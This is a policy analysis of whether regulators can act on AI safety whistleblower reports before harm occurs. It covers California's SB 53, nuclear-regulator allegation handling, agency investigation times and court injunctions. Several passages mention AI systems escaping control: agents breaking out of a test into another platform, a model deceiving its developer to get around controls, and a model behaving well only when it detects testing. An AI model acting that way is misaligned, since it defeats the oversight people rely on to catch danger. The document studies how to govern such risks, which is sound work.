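# Whether regulators can act on AI safety disclosures before harm occurs

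## What has to happen between a report and a prevented harm?

In 1985, the management scholars Near and Miceli defined a whistleblower as a current or former member of an organisation who discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices there to people who "may be able to effect action". *The Sound of Silence*, from the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada, describes this as perhaps the most frequently used definition. The word "may" matters when the employer is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, because the people who receive the warning may lack the staff, legal power or time to act.

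Whistleblower laws mostly concern the person who makes a report. They forbid employers to punish workers for certain reports of danger or wrongdoing, called protected disclosures. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research group LawAI, argues that workers who expect to lose their jobs for reporting a crime will keep quiet, and the public will lose information it needs. If the employer retaliates anyway, the worker can sue or complain to an agency, and may get money or the job back.

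California's SB 53, the state's 2025 act on frontier developers, bans retaliation against safety staff who warn the state's Attorney General of a catastrophic risk, but it does not require any official to act on the warning. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Attorney General "may transmit" such a report to other parts of government, but the act does not require anyone to investigate it.

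The same worker may file both a hazard report, to have an authority look at something dangerous, and a retaliation complaint, to have it look at how her employer treated her for speaking up. She can win the retaliation complaint without the model becoming any safer.

Most people who report wrongdoing have something to lose. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) studies a random sample of well-known cases from 1978 to 2020. At least nine in ten of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation at fault, most of them as mid-level employees or executives, and 57–67% suffered retaliation.

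### The chain, and an engineer with 30 days

For a disclosure to prevent a harm, an insider has to notice the danger and report it to an authority. The authority has to pick the report out from the rest, investigate it, find a legal power that fits, and use that power. Then the developer has to comply, and its compliance has to lower the danger. If each of these eight steps had a 90% chance of success, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed about 43% of the time, so a system can fail more often than it works even when each step usually succeeds. The 90% figure is illustrative, and real steps aren't independent (a well-documented report makes every later step easier).

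In a hypothetical case, a safety engineer in California learns that a model due for release in 30 days has no filter to block requests for help with biological weapons, though her company's published safety policy requires one.

She had to be in a position to notice the gap. Frontier developers often give safety testing to contractors, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's protections cover only employees. She might also notice the gap but assume that a colleague will fill it before the release. That assumption is reasonable with a month to go, but it delays a report by days.

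Next she has to tell someone. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample went first to someone inside the organisation, though at least 83% had gone outside by their last report. Suppose the engineer uses the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires large developers to provide. The act entitles her to a monthly update, and the company must share such reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A company could meet both requirements and still start selling the model before its directors hear about the filter.

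Reporting outside the company is harder. Money can hold people back. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). Trade secrets are another obstacle. According to LawAI, federal law protects a person who discloses them to an official in confidence, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observed that a developer may break no law by releasing a model against its own safety protocol. SB 53 has since required developers with revenue above $500 million to follow their own published frameworks, so whether an engineer is protected when she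 reports such a release depends on the size of her employer.

Legal protection for a disclosure also depends on who receives it. At the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. It accused them of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation and said that they had broken company procedures, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. The three deny having gone beyond their jobs. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026), written by advocates for whistleblowers, reports that one of them says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to such organisations. The public statements don't settle who is right. SB 53 protects safety staff who go to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people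 inside the company, but its list does not include outside safety organisations.

The engineer writes to the Attorney General on day 10, and someone then has to notice her letter. The best-known American whistleblower office belongs to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, which received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 fiscal year. Beri and Baker cite an estimate of 30 to 50 staff for sorting them, or two to three tips per person every working day. An AI office would presumably get far fewer, but it would still need a reader who understands why a missing filter in this model deserves attention before the end of the month.

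That reader must then find out whether the report is true. The office has to understand the claim, test it and work out what to do, as Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. But the evidence is on the company's computers. If the company replies that it always meant to add the filter in the last week, an official with no access to the model can't easily show otherwise. Even Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with real technical skill, depends on voluntary cooperation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that this does not guarantee access before release.

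Suppose the investigator confirms the gap on day 24. The authority would then need a halt order, which is a binding order to stop training, internal use, release or continued supply of a model. If the investigation were still running, the authority would need an interim order, which is a temporary halt order issued before the investigation ends. LawAI doubts that California's authorities have clear powers of this sort. SB 53 makes the engineer's employer liable to a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but a fine does not block a release.

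An authority with the power to act may hesitate to use it. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, podcast host Rob Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated. To halt a model's training, the Commerce Secretary would have to sign off personally, then prove to a court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work. The order would lapse after 45 days. An official with one disputed letter and six days left might well decide to wait.

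The developer must then comply with the order, and compliance can fail without anyone noticing. The company may install a filter that satisfies the wording of the order but that a determined user can bypass. The order may also come after an irreversible event, such as the theft of the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it, so a filter on the company's own service does not restrict the thief.

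A report can also prevent harm without going through every step in the chain. The engineer's manager may fix the filter on day 3, before anyone outside the company hears of it. The company's lawyers may advise a delay once they learn that the Attorney General has a letter, even without an order. Such cases leave little public trace, so the public record probably understates how often reports prevent harm.

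### Prevention, damage control and blame

If the report leads the company to add the filter before day 30, or to postpone the release until it has, the disclosure has prevented the reported harm. If the model goes out on time and the report leads an authority to get it withdrawn on day 50, the disclosure has limited a harm already under way, but anyone who obtained dangerous instructions in those 20 days keeps them. If a court fines the company a year later, the disclosure has helped to assign responsibility, which may matter to victims and to the company's competitors but comes too late to prevent the misuse.

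Advocates and officials often count all of these as success. Beri and Baker introduce the SEC's programme with the more than $4 billion in penalties it recovered between 2010 and 2023, which measures responsibility assigned. In 80% of their cases the wrongdoing was ongoing, and where its end is known it had typically lasted about three years. A report that ends a fraud in its third year is useful, but it limits and punishes harm rather than preventing it. A single catastrophic event doesn't go on for years, so a report can't cut it short in the same way. The sample can't show how often insiders prevent harm, though, because it includes only tips that succeeded and leans towards famous cases, and prevented disasters seldom become famous.

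California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but most of the events in that category involve actual death, injury or damage. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks with software tools and little human direction) broke out of an OpenAI test and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California officials said this did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. To learn of dangers before anyone is harmed, the state therefore depends largely on developers' own summaries of risk and on workers' hazard reports.

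### Training, internal deployment and release

The 30-day count assumes that the danger begins on release day. Often it doesn't.

A developer first trains a model, adjusting its weights over a long computing run. An authority that orders a stop during training can keep a dangerous capability from coming into existence, but it would have to act on a forecast of what the finished model could do. The company then usually deploys the model internally, for its own staff, sometimes without ever releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this stage deserves separate attention. Companies often run internal versions that comply with any request, and may let them change code or start new training runs, all out of sight of customers, outside researchers and journalists. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock,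 Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that internal use faces limited external oversight. Release makes the model visible to outsiders. The company can still switch the model off after release if it sells access through its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of the weights once it has published them.

In the engineer's case, the model may have been running inside the company for weeks without its filter. That hardly matters if the worry is a stranger who wants a biological weapon, and an order against release would deal with most of the danger. But if the missing safeguard were one that stops the model from evading its developer's control, the exposure would have begun with internal use. An order against release would not address that, and the engineer would not have had 30 days before the exposure began.

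The British MPs want a regulator that could step in at each stage. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, its powers would include pausing high-risk training and testing, delaying or prohibiting deployment, and suspending services. Such a regulator could prevent more harm by stepping in earlier, but it would then know less without help from insiders. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site and see live monitoring data.

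### Too late, or early enough to matter?

One view is that disclosures arrive too late and reach authorities that can't do much with them. Wiblin writes that "there often just won't be time to wait for governments", and puts more hope in staff who object loudly, in journalists and in public anger. LawAI's account of California's missing powers supports this view, and so does a survey of frontier lab employees by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. Every respondent had little or no confidence that government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch don't give the number of respondents, and people who answer a whistleblower group's survey may be more distrustful than their colleagues. But even unjustified distrust can discourage people from reporting. At least 40% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers, all of whom did speak up, were troubled by doubt that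 anyone would act.

The opposing view is based on how little an authority can see. LawAI calls whistleblower laws "an information-gathering authority," a cheap way to get important facts from the few people who have them. Sayidali and colleagues argue that employees see the risks first. They imagine an employee who had identified the danger before the Hugging Face breach and told the government, and argue that the law might not have protected that person. A federal bill to fill the gap, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Even so, an early report in that example could have been useful, because a warning before the test would have left time to change it. Experts in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024)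 also described whistleblower protections as an early warning system, although several doubted that the protections work in practice.

The two camps agree on most of the facts, and both can draw arguments from Ganz and Koch. The camps disagree about what the authority lacks most. If it has no power to stop a release, an earlier warning mostly gives it more days in which it can only make requests. If it has the power and lacks only the information, the value of a warning depends on whether it leaves the authority enough time to act before the harm. The engineer who writes on day 10 leaves it 20 days to do everything from opening her letter to enforcing an order.

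## How long do regulators take to investigate what insiders report?

Twenty days is very little by the standards of the American agencies that have handled insiders' reports for decades. Their records give some idea of how quickly an AI regulator could work, but the figures are easy to misread because auditors have mostly timed retaliation complaints. An agency can deal with a reported danger in a week and then spend two years on the dismissal of the worker who reported it.

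### Retaliation complaints

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, inspects workplaces for hazards and investigates retaliation complaints under many federal laws. Depending on the law, it has 30, 60 or 90 days to finish a retaliation investigation, according to FEDweek, a news service for federal employees. It often takes far longer. In the first quarter of 2020, OSHA took an average of 279 days to close a case, up from 238 days in a 2015 audit, according to Law360's *Key OSHA Virus Whistleblower Insights From Watchdog Audit*.

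The longest delays on record come from Region IX, the OSHA region that includes California. The Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General sampled 75 complaints from October 2010 to September 2018 and found that OSHA had exceeded the legal time limit in 66 of them, by an average of 634 days. With an overrun of that length, a case with a 90-day limit would take about two years. Despite the delays, 72 of the 75 investigations lacked at least one essential element.

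Region IX was probably worse than the rest of the country, because the auditors went there after an OSHA investigator reported breakdowns in how it handled complaints. JD Supra gives less severe figures, apparently from the 2015 audit, with 72% of investigations running late by an average of 163 days. The problems extended beyond Region IX and dated back to at least 2010, when the inspector general found that about 80% of investigations under three of the laws fell short on at least one of eight required elements, according to the Department of Labor OIG's *OSHA Needs to Continue to Strengthen Its Whistleblower Protection Programs* (2015).

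Appeals add to the wait. Auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, found that the first level of appeal took about nine months on average in fiscal year 2007. They also found that some cases at the final level took 30 days and others took more than five years.

None of these figures measures how soon anyone inspected the hazard. The retaliation complaint and the hazard can be handled by different agencies. In the US, a nuclear worker who suffers retaliation complains to the Department of Labor, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, looks into the safety problem behind the complaint. Under the NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), its staff look into the problem whatever the Department of Labor decides. If the worker never told the NRC about it, the staff get a copy of her complaint and open a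 file themselves.

OSHA had 736 inspectors in June 2025, down from 846 in February 2024, according to Safety+Health. It expected that it and its state partners would together have one inspector for about every 84,000 workers in 2026. The shortage makes it harder to carry out hazard inspections quickly, but these figures don't measure how long workers wait for one.

### How the nuclear programme sorts reports by urgency

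The NRC's allegation programme is the closest of these channels to what an AI regulator would need, because it handles technical claims about dangerous equipment that a company controls. The NRC defines an allegation as an unverified claim of impropriety or inadequacy in a regulated activity. It received 261 allegations in 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*. Many came from workers and contractors, and others came from members of the public, plant managers and the NRC's own staff.

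An employee who receives an allegation should pass it to a coordinator within five calendar days. The employee, a supervisor and the coordinator then make a first assessment of whether it raises an "overriding safety issue", defined as an actual or potential threat to public health, safety or security that is immediate or significant.

If it doesn't, the NRC generally doesn't test the claim or mention it to the company until a review board has met, normally within 30 days of receiving the allegation. The board consists of a senior manager, the coordinator and at least one other official. They judge how serious each concern is, choose how to check it (an inspection, a written question to the company, or help from specialists elsewhere in the agency) and set an expected completion time accordingly.

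When there is an overriding safety issue, managers can act immediately and alert the company before the board has met. The board then meets as soon as it can to confirm what they did. Staff normally question the company orally and follow up in writing. They don't wait for the worker's opinion of this approach, and they can reveal her identity if the danger requires it. They can even proceed when doing so might compromise an investigation into deliberate wrongdoing, if the responsible office decides the threat is immediate enough.

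The rulebook gives no number of days or hours for the urgent route. For ordinary cases, the goal is to resolve an allegation within 180 days, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*. A case still open after six months normally goes back to the board, and then again about every four months.

The most recent measured times come from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose Office of Investigations looks into deliberate or careless violations. The *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* records 62 completed investigations, all of which reached a finding within 12 months. The office also completed 36 shorter inquiries, in which it helps the NRC's technical staff with interviews and investigative work, all within 90 days.

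These results are good, but they cover only cases the office closed, and 39 of the year's 137 cases were still open at the end of the year. The 12-month figure also mixes retaliation cases with safety violations, since 23 of the 56 investigations the office opened that year concerned discrimination against workers.

Some allegations stay open much longer. The NRC's *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received* (2026) lists, by a count of its entries, about 80 allegations from outside the agency about operating reactors that were still open in June 2026. The Clinton plant in Illinois had open allegations received in three different years, so at least one had been open for roughly 18 months. The list doesn't separate safety concerns from retaliation complaints, so the oldest cases may be disputes about someone's job.

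### Financial tips and aviation disclosures

The Securities and Exchange Commission's headline results count cases and money, and don't give a typical time from tip to enforcement action. In fiscal year 2025 it filed 456 enforcement actions, of which 303 were new standalone cases. It also disclosed for the first time how many matters it had closed without bringing an action, which was 1,095, or more than three for every standalone case, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026).

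A case can take many years to reach a final judgment after the SEC files it. Of the $17.9 billion that the SEC won in orders that year, $14.9 billion came from the final judgment in the Stanford International Bank fraud case, which it had filed more than 15 years earlier (Debevoise & Plimpton, 2026). This example is extreme, and it measures the time from lawsuit to judgment. Courts can freeze a defendant's assets long before a final judgment, so the 15 years don't show that the fraud went unrestrained for that long.

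This section uses one case with known dates for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, because no average was available. On 4 January 2024, the Office of Special Counsel, which receives disclosures from federal employees, referred a whistleblower's report about FAA leadership to the Transportation Secretary. The department took 19 days to hand the investigation to the FAA's own audit office, according to the FAA (2024) report on the case. The office finished on 3 December, 334 days after the referral.

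That is how long a regulator took to investigate itself, and an inquiry into an airline or a manufacturer could be faster or slower. The FAA may also have begun to fix the problem before the report was complete. AVweb's *Whistleblower Prompts FAA Medical Review Changes* describes what appears to be the same case, which concerned medical reviews of air traffic controllers, and reports that the FAA had added 26 medical officers to its original 52 since autumn 2024.

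The Department of Transportation OIG examined the FAA audit office's work but did not measure how long it took. It found that the office kept no record of how it reviewed hotline investigations it had referred to other parts of the FAA. Without those records, even a quick answer is hard to trust, because nobody can show afterwards that a competent person checked it.

### Where the time goes

GAO auditors blamed delays in the Department of Labor's retaliation cases on rising caseloads, complicated cases and requests from the parties' lawyers. Some of the same problems delay investigations of hazard reports, and several get worse when the evidence is an unreleased AI model that only its developer can run.

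Regulators need time to sort through reports because they can't confirm most of them. Over the past five years, the NRC has confirmed about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about other users of nuclear material. If it stopped a plant for every allegation, most shutdowns would be based on claims it later couldn't confirm. The NRC can compare a report with decades of known faults, but an AI office would have to judge the seriousness of failures that nobody has seen before.

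Protecting a source's identity slows an investigation. The NRC's inspectors usually don't know who made the allegation they are checking, so they can't call that person to ask what they meant. Except in urgent cases, the agency generally avoids questioning the company if doing so would expose the source. Sources are harder to protect in a small workforce. The NRC withholds allegation statistics for most of its smaller licensees, partly because those companies could more easily work out who had made the allegation. At an AI developer, perhaps only a handful of people know that a particular filter is missing, and any question specific enough to be useful would point to them.

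The regulator then needs documents. The fastest way to get them is to ask the company, and the NRC prefers to do this where it can, because the company has its staff, equipment and records at hand. In about 2009, the NRC's policy was to send companies as many allegations as possible. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected and wanted it to send as few as possible.

The NRC's current rules partly address that objection. Except in urgent cases, staff generally don't question the company about an allegation against the senior managers who would normally receive the questions. This exception would matter a great deal in AI because senior managers presumably approve the release of frontier models. If an insider reported that they had ignored a safety rule, the regulator often couldn't take the quicker route of questioning the company and would have to find the records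 itself.

An unreleased model probably adds the most time to an investigation during technical assessment. An NRC inspector can go to the plant and look at the equipment, but an AI investigator needs access to the version of the model that the report describes, with the same safeguards and settings, and enough computing power and skill to test it. The developer may also change the model during testing, in which case the results describe a version that no longer exists. If testers fail to get a dangerous response, that is weak evidence that the model is safe, because a more skilful tester might succeed.

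How long an investigation takes depends on the claim. If an engineer reports that a filter is missing, a tester with access to the model could probably confirm it within a day or two. If she reports that a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the investigator may need to design new experiments, and could finish months later without a clear answer. In *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative wants the offices that receive these reports to have technical staff, or at least the money and legal right to consult independent experts quickly. This would help the offices find a tester sooner, but it wouldn't give the tester access to the model.

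When the NRC asks a company to review an allegation and reply in writing, NRC staff should also verify part of the reply independently. They can confirm that the records cited in the reply exist, compare it with recent inspections, ask further questions or inspect the plant themselves. If the company's review was superficial, they can ask for another. A regulator checking a developer's reply about an unreleased AI model may have no earlier inspections to compare it with, and most of the other checks would depend on access to the developer's computers.

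Lawyers advise the NRC's review board, and if an investigation confirms deliberate wrongdoing, the agency informs the Justice Department. If federal prosecutors take the case, the NRC generally suspends its own investigation and enforcement until they finish. This protects the prosecution but can delay the NRC's penalties. An AI regulator using a new law for the first time would probably need more legal advice than the NRC does, because no court would yet have ruled on what the law allows.

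Some of these steps could be faster in AI investigations. Much of the evidence is electronic, so a regulator with the right access could read test logs or query a model without travelling to a site. But the developer would have to set up that access, and doing so after a report arrives would use up part of the time available.

### Europe's deadlines for a reply

The EU Whistleblower Directive normally requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give the whistleblower feedback within three months, or within six months in justified cases. The AI Whistleblower Initiative criticised the experts advising California for not recommending similar timelines.

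Under the directive, feedback means telling the person who made the report what follow-up the authority has taken or plans to take, and why. An authority can therefore meet the three-month deadline by writing that it has opened an inquiry and intends to request documents. It must also follow up diligently, but the directive sets no date by which it must test a model or stop a release.

An engineer who writes to a regulator on day 10 about a model due for release on day 30 would get an acknowledgement by day 17. Under the normal deadline, the regulator could take until day 100 to send her feedback, ten weeks after the model went on sale.

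The deadline still gives the authority a reason to act. If it has taken no appropriate action on a worker's report by then, she can go public and keep her legal protection. She doesn't have to wait if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the public faces imminent danger. The NRC's deadlines for letters are looser. It normally has 30 days to send an acknowledgement, and then has to send an update at least every 180 days while the case stays open.

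### Which durations carry over to AI

The table combines measured times with rules and goals, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

| Channel | Type of report | What the clock measures | Duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA, nationwide | Retaliation | Time to close an investigation | 279 days on average | First quarter of 2020 |
| OSHA, Region IX | Retaliation | Overrun beyond the legal limit | 634 days on average | 66 late cases in a sample of 75, from 2010–2018 |
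| Department of Labor, first appeal | Retaliation | Time to decide an appeal | About 9 months on average | Fiscal year 2007 |
| NRC review board | Hazard and retaliation | Receipt to first meeting | 30 days, or as soon as possible if urgent | Rule, 2024 |
| NRC allegation programme | Hazard and retaliation | Receipt to resolution | 180 days | Goal |
| NRC short inquiries | Regulatory concerns without a specific claim of wrongdoing | Time to close an inquiry | Within 90 days | 36 inquiries, fiscal year 2025 |
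| NRC investigations | Safety violations and retaliation | Time to reach a finding | Within 12 months | 62 investigations, fiscal year 2025 |
| SEC | Financial fraud | Lawsuit to final judgment | More than 15 years | One extreme case |
| FAA | Hazard and mismanagement | Referral to investigation report | 334 days | One case, 2024 |
| EU directive | Any report it covers | Receipt to acknowledgement; time to feedback | 7 days; normally 3 months | Legal deadlines |

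The OSHA and appeal figures apply only to the AI worker's dispute with her employer. They suggest that she could wait a long time to get her job back or receive back pay, which may discourage her colleagues from reporting. Neither these figures nor the SEC's 15 years can be used to predict how soon anyone would examine the model.

The NRC's 90 days and 12 months are the best available estimates of how long it takes to investigate a disputed technical claim, but they are probably too short for AI. The NRC works with licensed companies, inspectors who know the plants, and established safety standards. A new AI office investigating how an unreleased model behaves would start with less of all three. A simple claim about a missing safeguard could take far less time if the office already had access to the model.

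The NRC's urgent route is the most useful precedent for a release that is weeks away, because it lets officials approach the company before they have established all the facts. How well it would work in AI depends on whether officials could recognise an urgent report and what they could make the developer do. The ordinary route would be too slow for the engineer's case, because a review board that received her letter on day 10 and took the normal 30 days would first discuss it on day 40, ten days after the release.

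## What can American authorities do with a report about an AI developer?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a plant to shut down when it decides that a reported danger is urgent, because nobody may run a reactor without its licence. No American statute requires a licence to train or release a frontier model, so an official who wants to stop one has to use a power that legislators wrote mainly for something else, such as consumer protection, the supervision of charities or export control. How well that power fits depends on what the insider has reported and on whether the model is still in training, running inside the company or already on sale.

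### SB 53 and the hazard report

California matters most among the states because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects hazard reports only from "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists, even if the company has broken no law. They may report it to the Attorney General, federal authorities, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

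Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not reports of danger alone. LawAI thinks the courts may have to settle who is covered. A broad reading of the definition could include anyone who works on information security.

The Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency, isn't on the list of recipients, although developers send it their incident reports. So a covered employee who warned OES of a danger that broke no law might lack the act's protection. The general law would protect her if she reported a violation to the same office, but few engineers would know the difference without a lawyer.

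The act sets no deadline for the Attorney General to read or investigate what the employee sends. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized annual summary of the employee reports it has reviewed. The employee could also call the state's whistleblower hotline, which the Attorney General runs. LawAI notes that the office then has to refer the call to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation, but it's hard to say which authority that would be for an unreleased AI model.

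Developers have firmer duties than officials do. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which could be the police rather than OES. OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

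Both deadlines run from the discovery of an incident, usually after the harm has occurred. The theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. These provisions therefore don't require a company to tell OES about a theft until the stolen copy has hurt someone, and by then no order could retrieve it. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category requires no injury, so the state could receive a report before any harm occurs.

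Large developers must also send OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The engineer's whole 30 days could fall between two summaries.

Only the Attorney General can sue for fines under the act, which are capped at $1 million. A large developer can be fined if it fails to file or publish a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about its risks, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own safety framework. The cap is 0.2% of the annual revenue that makes a developer "large". Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them. The Attorney General may also have to prove that a company crosses the computing threshold for frontier developers. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only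 OpenAI as a large one.

The act does not let either office stop a model's training, internal deployment or release. It provides for injunctions (court orders to do something or to stop doing it) only for employees who suffer retaliation. These orders can come fairly quickly, because a court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the employee's rights. The order stays in force while the company appeals.

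### Does the Attorney General need a broken law?

Among other doubts about California's powers, LawAI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken the law. Read on its own, SB 53 supports this, because it protects reports of danger but doesn't penalise creating a catastrophic risk.

The engineer's case seems stronger, but it depends on her company's published framework, which requires the missing filter and which the company wrote and can rewrite. If the company is a large developer, releasing the model without the filter would break the framework and therefore the act. But after a material change to its framework, a large developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Her employer could drop the requirement on day 29, release the model on day 30 and publish the change and its justification on day 59. The release would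 be just as dangerous but might no longer violate the act. The Attorney General could still argue that the company had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, but that case would be harder to make than one based on a missing filter.

LawAI's finding is less persuasive as a description of all the Attorney General's powers. SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, and some of the office's powers are much older and broader than those in SB 53.

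One of these is the subpoena. California's Government Code lets the Attorney General demand documents and testimony during an investigation without first proving a violation. California courts have followed the US Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *United States v. Morton Salt*, which allowed an agency to investigate just to check that a company was obeying the law. The demand must concern something within the office's authority and be reasonably specific. A subpoena for the engineer's company could ask for test results, risk assessments and messages about the filter. It is much less certain that a subpoena could force the company to let state experts run an unreleased model. If the company refused to comply, the office would need a court to enforce the demand, and the dispute could last longer than the 20 days.

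California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is "unlawful" if it violates another statute, so a breach of SB 53 could presumably support a claim. A practice can also be "unfair" without breaking another statute, though California courts have disagreed about how to define the word. A court can stop anyone who "proposes to engage" in such a practice, so the Attorney General could sue before a product is released. It would be hard to persuade a judge that selling a risky product is unfair competition when no statute forbids it, particularly if the company's rivals sell something similar.

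The Attorney General could also sue for public nuisance, even if the developer has broken no statute. In California, a public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as health or safety. Ten Californian cities and counties sued on this basis against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. Santa Clara County brought the original case in 2000, and the companies settled in 2019. The state would have to prove a threatened nuisance if an AI model had not yet harmed anyone, as the lead paint companies had, and courts usually want strong evidence that the harm is coming.

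The Attorney General can investigate a hazard report without a known violation, but must ask a judge to order a halt. LawAI is right that the mandate isn't clear, which could matter a great deal to an official deciding whether one disputed letter is worth the office's time. The state sued OpenAI in 2026, so it is evidently willing to take a frontier developer to court.

### What SB 1047 would have changed

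California came close to adopting a much clearer power in 2024. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, would have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill defined critical harms as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or other harms of comparable severity. Before training a covered model, the developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely.

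The Attorney General could have sued for an injunction. For violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If that computing power had cost $500 million, the maximum penalty would have been $50 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

A judge would still have had to approve any order, but would have asked whether the risk was unreasonable, and the engineer's evidence would have directly addressed that question. Her case also wouldn't have depended on the wording of her employer's framework, which the company could change.

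Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, so it might miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous, while applying strict standards to basic uses of large ones. Developers also complained that they couldn't know in advance which risks a court would consider unreasonable. That complaint has some merit, because a vague prohibition can deter harmless releases as well as dangerous ones. SB 53 avoids the problem by mostly letting companies set their own safety standards, but the state then loses much of its power to object to those standards.

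### What a judge needs before stopping a model

A full trial over a frontier model could take years, so the state would need a preliminary injunction, an interim court order. In federal court, the party asking for one must normally show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order is in the public interest. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about whether Navy sonar exercises would injure whales, and held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm isn't enough.

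California state courts weigh the likelihood that the plaintiff will win against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. If a statute specifically authorises the injunction and the government will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm.

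A judge can grant a temporary restraining order within a day or so, and in California a hearing on a longer order normally follows within 15 days, or 22 if there is good reason. A court could therefore act within the engineer's 20 days, though the evidence is a harder problem than the timing.

Suppose an expert estimates a 2% chance that the model, if released without its filter, would help someone kill 1,000 people over the next year. The expected toll is 20 deaths, and most people would probably accept a month's delay to avoid that. But a judge who has to decide whether the harm is likely would see a 98% chance that it won't happen. The company's losses from the delay would be close to certain, and its accountants could put a figure on them.

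The company would also dispute the 2%. There is no long record of similar releases to calculate it from, so it would rest on tests and the expert's judgement. The company's expert might say 0.01%, which lowers the expected toll to 0.1 deaths. A judge with no technical background would have to choose between estimates that differ by a factor of 200. The company could also argue that the dangerous information is already available elsewhere. SB 53 partly supports this argument, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes such information.

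Courts have sometimes acted on uncertain danger. In April 1974, a federal judge shut down the Reserve Mining Company's plant in Minnesota, which was discharging asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, a source of drinking water. An appeals court suspended the order within days, and later found that nobody had shown the fibres were likely to harm people who drank them. In 1975, the full appeals court nevertheless held that a federal pollution law against discharges that endangered health could cover a potential threat. It gave the company reasonable time to stop, and the discharge into the lake ended in 1980. The statute's wording helped, because a law that covers endangerment doesn't require proof that people will probably die. But a similar delay wouldn't help the engineer, because giving her employer a few months to install the filter while it sold the model would allow the exposure she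 wanted to prevent.

The state has the easiest case when it hardly has to argue about probabilities. If the framework still requires the filter and the company plans to release the model without it, a few documents could prove the coming violation. A hazard report is therefore more useful in court when it also shows a broken promise. An insider's report that a model might be deceiving its testers may give the Attorney General a weaker case, even if the danger is greater.

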